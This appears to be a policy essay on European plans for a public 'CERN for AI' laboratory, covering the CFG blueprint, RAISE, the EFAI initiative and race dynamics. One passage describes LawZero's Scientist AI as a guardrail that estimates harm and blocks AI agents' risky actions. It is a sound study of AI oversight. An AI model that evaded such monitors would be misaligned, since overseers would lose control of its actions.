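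The same article proposes that governments and partner companies become shareholders in the laboratory and receive dividends from its commercial models. The laboratory would still have rivals, and the article expresses hope for a multi-trillion-euro market share and says this may be the EU's last chance to catch up.

### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

The original CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. People have borrowed its name for very different institutions.

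| Meaning | Nearest example | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| A shared research centre that gives scientists computers, models and data | RAISE, an EU programme | Small, because it trains no frontier models |
| A safety institute that tests other developers' models | Britain's AI Security Institute | It does not compete |
| A catch-up laboratory that trains its own models | The Centre for Future Generations' plan | It adds a competitor |
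| A merger of all the leading projects | None | It would end the race between the members |

The claim about competitive dynamics is doubtful for a catch-up laboratory, which is what Reddel and Pataki want, but it is easy to accept for a research centre, a safety institute or a full merger.

European politicians have used the phrase "CERN for AI" loosely. In February 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called the planned gigafactories "akin to a CERN for AI", EUbusiness reported, though a gigafactory is a data centre that many users share. That October, the Commission presented RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe) as another step towards a CERN for AI, and started a pilot the next month.

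*The RAISE trilemma*, by the Centre for Future Generations, criticised the Commission for trying to do too many things at once. RAISE could help academics get computing time, fund risky projects that companies might turn into products, or become a frontier laboratory with its own staff. The Centre thought RAISE's design, a network with a secretariat to coordinate grants, suited only the first of these.

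RAISE has since developed in that direction. In October 2026, the Commission invited companies and foundations to donate models, computing time, data and training to scientists. Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind were among the first to pledge contributions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). RAISE relies on help from frontier developers, so it is hardly racing them.

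### The Centre for Future Generations' plan

In its 2024 plan, CFG advised the EU to have the laboratory run three to ten research programmes on neglected ways of making AI trustworthy, rather than try to beat American companies at their own methods. One programme might design systems that provably stay within set limits, and another might develop tools for examining what happens inside a model. The laboratory could also train large general-purpose models, partly to earn money and partly to give its researchers practice.

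The budget was €30–35 billion over three years. CFG's detailed estimate comes to €31.5 billion:

| Item | Billions of euros |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" | 13 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 6.5 |
| Connections between the chips | 5 |
| 3,000 staff | 4.5 |
| Energy | 1.5 |
| Other running costs | 1 |

At CFG's own electricity price, the energy would cost closer to €0.9 billion, which hardly affects the total. The number of chips matters much more. Each superchip contains two AI chips, so the laboratory would have about a million H100-equivalents. CFG thought in 2024 that this would make it competitive with the leading companies by 2026. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and Leicht's project would buy the equivalent of 7.5 million. The same budget today would pay for a laboratory well behind the frontier, unless its new methods needed much less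 computing power.

CFG proposed two tiers of security, based on a five-level scale from the think tank RAND. Open research would have level 1 or 2, enough to stop amateurs and most opportunistic criminals. Sensitive research would have level 3 or 4, and level 4 should stop most standard operations by the world's best hacking organisations. Only level 5 is meant to withstand those organisations' top-priority operations, and CFG would add it later if the work became valuable enough. But a foreign intelligence service would probably make a successful European laboratory a top priority, so the laboratory would need level 5 before it succeeded.

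The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, which followed in early 2025, sets out who would run the laboratory. A board of political representatives from the member countries would decide strategy and leave daily decisions to the laboratory's leaders. Two boards of independent experts would advise it, one on whether the work still served the mission and the other on training and releasing large models. Companies could advise but would have no control. Britain, Switzerland and Canada could be founding members alongside EU countries.

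In a 2026 comment on the newsletter Silicon Continent, someone who identifies as a co-author of "the CERN for AI piece" writes that they have moved away from the plan's most ambitious part, a publicly funded effort to compete directly with frontier laboratories. The change is easy to understand, because competing has become much more expensive since 2024. The commenter is also sceptical about relying on Chinese open models, which look worse in independent tests than in their developers' own, and still thinks Europe should build more compute.

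### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory that will practise open science and look beyond large language models. It will take on projects that are too slow for venture capital and need too much computing for a university.

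EFAI starts with more than €1 billion. Its founding private partners have committed €800 million over five years. They include the American chip company AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl supermarkets. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours of public computing a year for five years. The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

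It appears to have grown out of the European Frontier AI initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025. *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the launch was due in late March. The launch came eight months later, and by then the word "Frontier" in the name had been replaced with "Future".

A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, so 100 million GPU-hours is the work of about 11,400 chips running all year. One planned gigafactory should have at least 100,000 chips, nearly nine times as many. If EFAI's chips are about as fast as an H100, OpenAI had roughly 150 times the computing power of those 11,400 chips at the end of 2025.

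EFAI could still train a respectable model. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that. A whole year's allowance therefore comes to

10⁸ hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations

If EFAI used all of its computing hours on a single training run, the model would barely pass California's threshold for a frontier model. If it kept 90% for experiments and other research, as OpenAI did in 2024, its main run would be slightly smaller than Mistral's run for Large 4. Even that might be difficult, because the hours may come from supercomputers in several countries. Chips in one training run have to exchange data very quickly, which is hard to do between distant sites.

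At about $3 an hour, the computing would be worth some $300 million a year, and the private partners would contribute about $180 million a year. The total is a little more than the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax together spent on research computing in about a year. But those companies got close to the frontier by following it, while EFAI wants to find something new.

### A way into the race or around it

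MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists four early priorities for the forerunner. Two of them, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and agentic AI, are central to what OpenAI and Anthropic already do. The other two, physical AI (such as robots) and "world models" (which learn to predict how their surroundings will change), are further from the main commercial contest, though Google DeepMind works on both. If EFAI keeps all four, it will be a small competitor to OpenAI and Anthropic in the first two areas and face less commercial competition in the others.

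A laboratory that uses a different method stays out of the race as long as the method doesn't work well. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader cuts its precautions only when a rival might overtake it. EFAI's researchers would also have less reason to hurry without a commercial model to compare theirs with every month.

Success would be harder for EFAI to handle. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. If companies with more chips did the same with a design EFAI published, EFAI would have sped up the race without taking part in it. It could keep the design secret, but then it would be competing and breaking its promise of open science.

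Publishing would do much more good if EFAI discovered a way to make models more reliable or easier to control, because its rivals could copy that too. The effect on the race depends heavily on what the laboratory looks for. CFG's plan is stronger on this point than MLex's list because most of the plan's examples concern control and reliability. But some discoveries would make models both safer and more capable. For example, a model that reasons more reliably is more capable and also safer for a hospital to use.

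### What takes the shareholders' place

Governments also expect results from the work they fund. When eight European companies promised that week to speed up AI development, President Macron, one of EFAI's main sponsors, said "we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. In May, Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, launched a €125 million programme to create frontier laboratories in Europe. Jano Costard, who leads its challenges, argued that global competition was moving too fast to wait for others to enter the market, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026).

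Governments seeking national prestige can rush a project as much as investors can. On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members. NASA had no shareholders, but a presidential commission found that its ambitious flight schedule had put pressure on the whole programme.

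**Elections** also set deadlines. France elects a new president in April 2027 and Macron cannot stand again, so EFAI should open around the time he leaves office. His successor may want quick results or lose interest in a predecessor's project. The five-year funding gives the laboratory some protection, but its computing time is still only planned.

Member countries also expect a share of the work. The European Space Agency (ESA) awards contracts to each country's companies roughly in proportion to what the country pays in. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) recommends ESA as a model because its council sets strategy and leaves operations to its director general, but governments might want to copy the contract rule too. CFG wanted no more than five computing sites, and criticised an earlier European project that divided less than €100 million for language models among 16 countries. EFAI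 will use the same legal form as that project, a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium. Sharing out the work would probably slow the laboratory down, but such delays would not make its models safer.

Military interest may be the strongest of these pressures. The Centre for Future Generations' high-security programmes could include cyber defence and intelligence gathering. The centre's *Frontier AI initiative*, an article on EFAI's forerunner, recommends that it take on "security-sensitive and dual-use work". Governments that came to see the laboratory as part of their defences would want it to keep up with Chinese laboratories and publish less.

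A military project can also continue after the threat that justified it has gone. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had good evidence that Germany was not close to building one, but the project continued. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience.

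Commercial pressure could also return. CFG suggests that EU countries might jointly borrow the money for its laboratory, and that the laboratory should then be designed to pay for itself. Officials who had to repay a loan would want a product for much the same reason as investors. CFG also warns that some partner companies may try to sacrifice trustworthiness for speed. If the €800 million is part of EFAI's first €1 billion or so, companies are providing most of its initial budget, though they may have less influence than that suggests because the states provide the computers.

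EFAI also aims to create new European companies. The Centre for Future Generations praises the forerunner's non-profit form because it would protect researchers from pressure to "release or perish". The Centre also approves of the plan to hand over successful projects once "private capital can take over". Private investors are most likely to want a project when its technology is good enough to sell, so projects would lose this protection just as their technology became more powerful.

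### Why the original CERN could be patient

CERN's founders had mixed motives. Seifert describes his informal history of them as close to propaganda and partly guesswork, so its details may be unreliable. In his account, the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi did most of the organising. Many of Italy's best physicists had left for the United States, and Amaldi wanted a machine that would keep the rest in Europe. He had turned down a post in Chicago because he disliked the secrecy that came with military interest.

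Seifert argues that the American physicist Isidor Rabi helped to found CERN because a shared laboratory suited the United States. It would bring West Germany back into European science and, without reactors, would not help anyone build a bomb. Military considerations therefore shaped CERN from the beginning, mostly by keeping weapons research out. Its convention excludes work for military purposes and requires it to make its results public.

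An AI laboratory could adopt the same rule but would struggle to apply it. Particle collisions have few military uses, but a general-purpose model that repairs a hospital's software can also find weaknesses in an enemy's software. If the laboratory published the model's weights, any army could use them.

CERN sells no product, but it competed with American laboratories to find new particles, and its discovery of the W and Z bosons in 1983 was a matter of pride in both Europe and America. CERN stood to lose prestige and perhaps a Nobel Prize. The stakes in AI may be higher, because a country that came second might lose an industry or a military advantage.

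The best evidence for Reddel and Pataki's claim comes from CERN in 2000. The laboratory was about to close its main collider when physicists saw hints of the Higgs boson, a particle they had sought for decades. An American collider was about to restart and might have found it first. CERN kept its machine running for about another month, then closed it to build a better one in the same tunnel. The hints turned out to be false, and CERN discovered the particle with the new machine in 2012. A public laboratory with secure funding can evidently stop even when a rival might make the discovery first, although CERN stopped to get to its next machine sooner.

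An AI lab would also have to replace its equipment much more often than CERN does. CERN still uses an accelerator that it switched on in 1959, while the Centre for Future Generations expects AI chips to last about four years, so EFAI could not wait ten years for new equipment as CERN can. Recruitment would be harder too. CERN offers physicists machines that they can find nowhere else, but EFAI would have to recruit researchers who could use far more chips at OpenAI or Google and earn much more there. It might still attract people who want to publish.

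### A non-profit built for safety

LawZero, based in Montreal, has less reason to race than EFAI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched it in June 2025 with about $30 million from philanthropists. Its main project, Scientist AI, is a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for AI agents. When an agent proposed an action, such as running a program on a company's server, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the system would block the action if the estimate were above a set limit. Scientist AI would also give its answers as probabilities, so that users could see how uncertain each answer was.

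LawZero can make progress without having the most capable model or selling anything, and its donors do not expect a return. A guardrail that other developers adopted would make their agents less dangerous without giving them a new competitor. But developers would need a reason to adopt it, because checking every action costs money and sometimes blocks harmless work.

Bengio has said that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. LawZero can begin with open models and modest experiments, but as agents improve, it will have to move back towards the frontier by building stronger models or getting access to someone else's. Like OpenAI in its early years, it could then need more money than donors will give. It could avoid turning to investors by using public computers or by persuading the leading companies to train guardrails themselves, but it would then depend on a government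 or on the companies it wants to make safer.

### Rules that would weaken each pressure

A sponsor that still wants a public laboratory can decide some things before it opens. Several existing plans already include useful rules.

| Rule | Pressure it would weaken | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term funding | Elections and the need for quick results | CERN's members commit for at least seven years, and EFAI's private partners for five |
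| A minimum share for basic research | Drift towards products | The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint reserves at least 25% of computing and staff spending |
| Release rules agreed in advance | Rushing to publish or sell | The blueprint restricts access in stages as models become more dangerous |
| A commitment to stop | Fear of a rival | Anthropic had one until February 2026 |
| Outside inspection | Hiding bad results | The blueprint includes public safety assessments and protection for whistleblowers |

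Funding is the easiest of these to get right. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) initially budgeted for only three years but later recommended longer commitments like CERN's. It would also consider the laboratory a success if only about a tenth of its programmes met their goals. Researchers with that much freedom to fail would have less reason to rush, provided that finance ministers still tolerated failure after the first few programmes missed their goals.

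The blueprint's release rules have a serious flaw. The laboratory would publish its safer models, license the weights of riskier ones to approved companies, and run the most dangerous models itself for paying customers. Keeping the most dangerous models in-house is sensible for security, because nobody outside would hold the weights. But the laboratory would then have a product team, and the Centre for Future Generations expects that the revenue could exceed the cost of the laboratory's programmes. The laboratory would therefore earn the most direct income from its most dangerous models, which would give it an incentive to release them quickly. A sponsor could remove that incentive by sending the revenue to member countries' general budgets, so that the laboratory would lose no revenue by delaying a release.

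A commitment to stop needs more detail than the existing plans give. The blueprint, which draws on Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies, would require stronger security, more monitoring or extra oversight once models pass certain capability thresholds. Both companies' policies have since become more flexible in responding to what rivals do. For a stop to be credible, the founding agreement would have to name the test results that end a training run and the people who judge them. It should also guarantee the staff's pay and let other scientists use the idle chips, which a government can arrange far more easily than a company that needs next year's revenue.

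Outside inspection is especially important for a research laboratory. The EU's AI Act exempts models that developers make and use only for scientific research, so a laboratory could keep a dangerous model in-house for a long time before the Act's main duties applied. The blueprint's expert boards would be independent of the laboratory's managers, but they would report to the governments that wanted the project to succeed. An inspector from a country outside the project would have less reason to be lenient. Britain's AI Security Institute would be a natural choice to inspect EFAI, since Britain is not one of EFAI's founders.

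EFAI could still adopt any of these rules. Its founding countries need approval for the consortium that will run it, and the laboratory does not open until spring. Agreeing on when to stop would be much easier now than after the laboratory has a promising model and several governments have taken credit for it.
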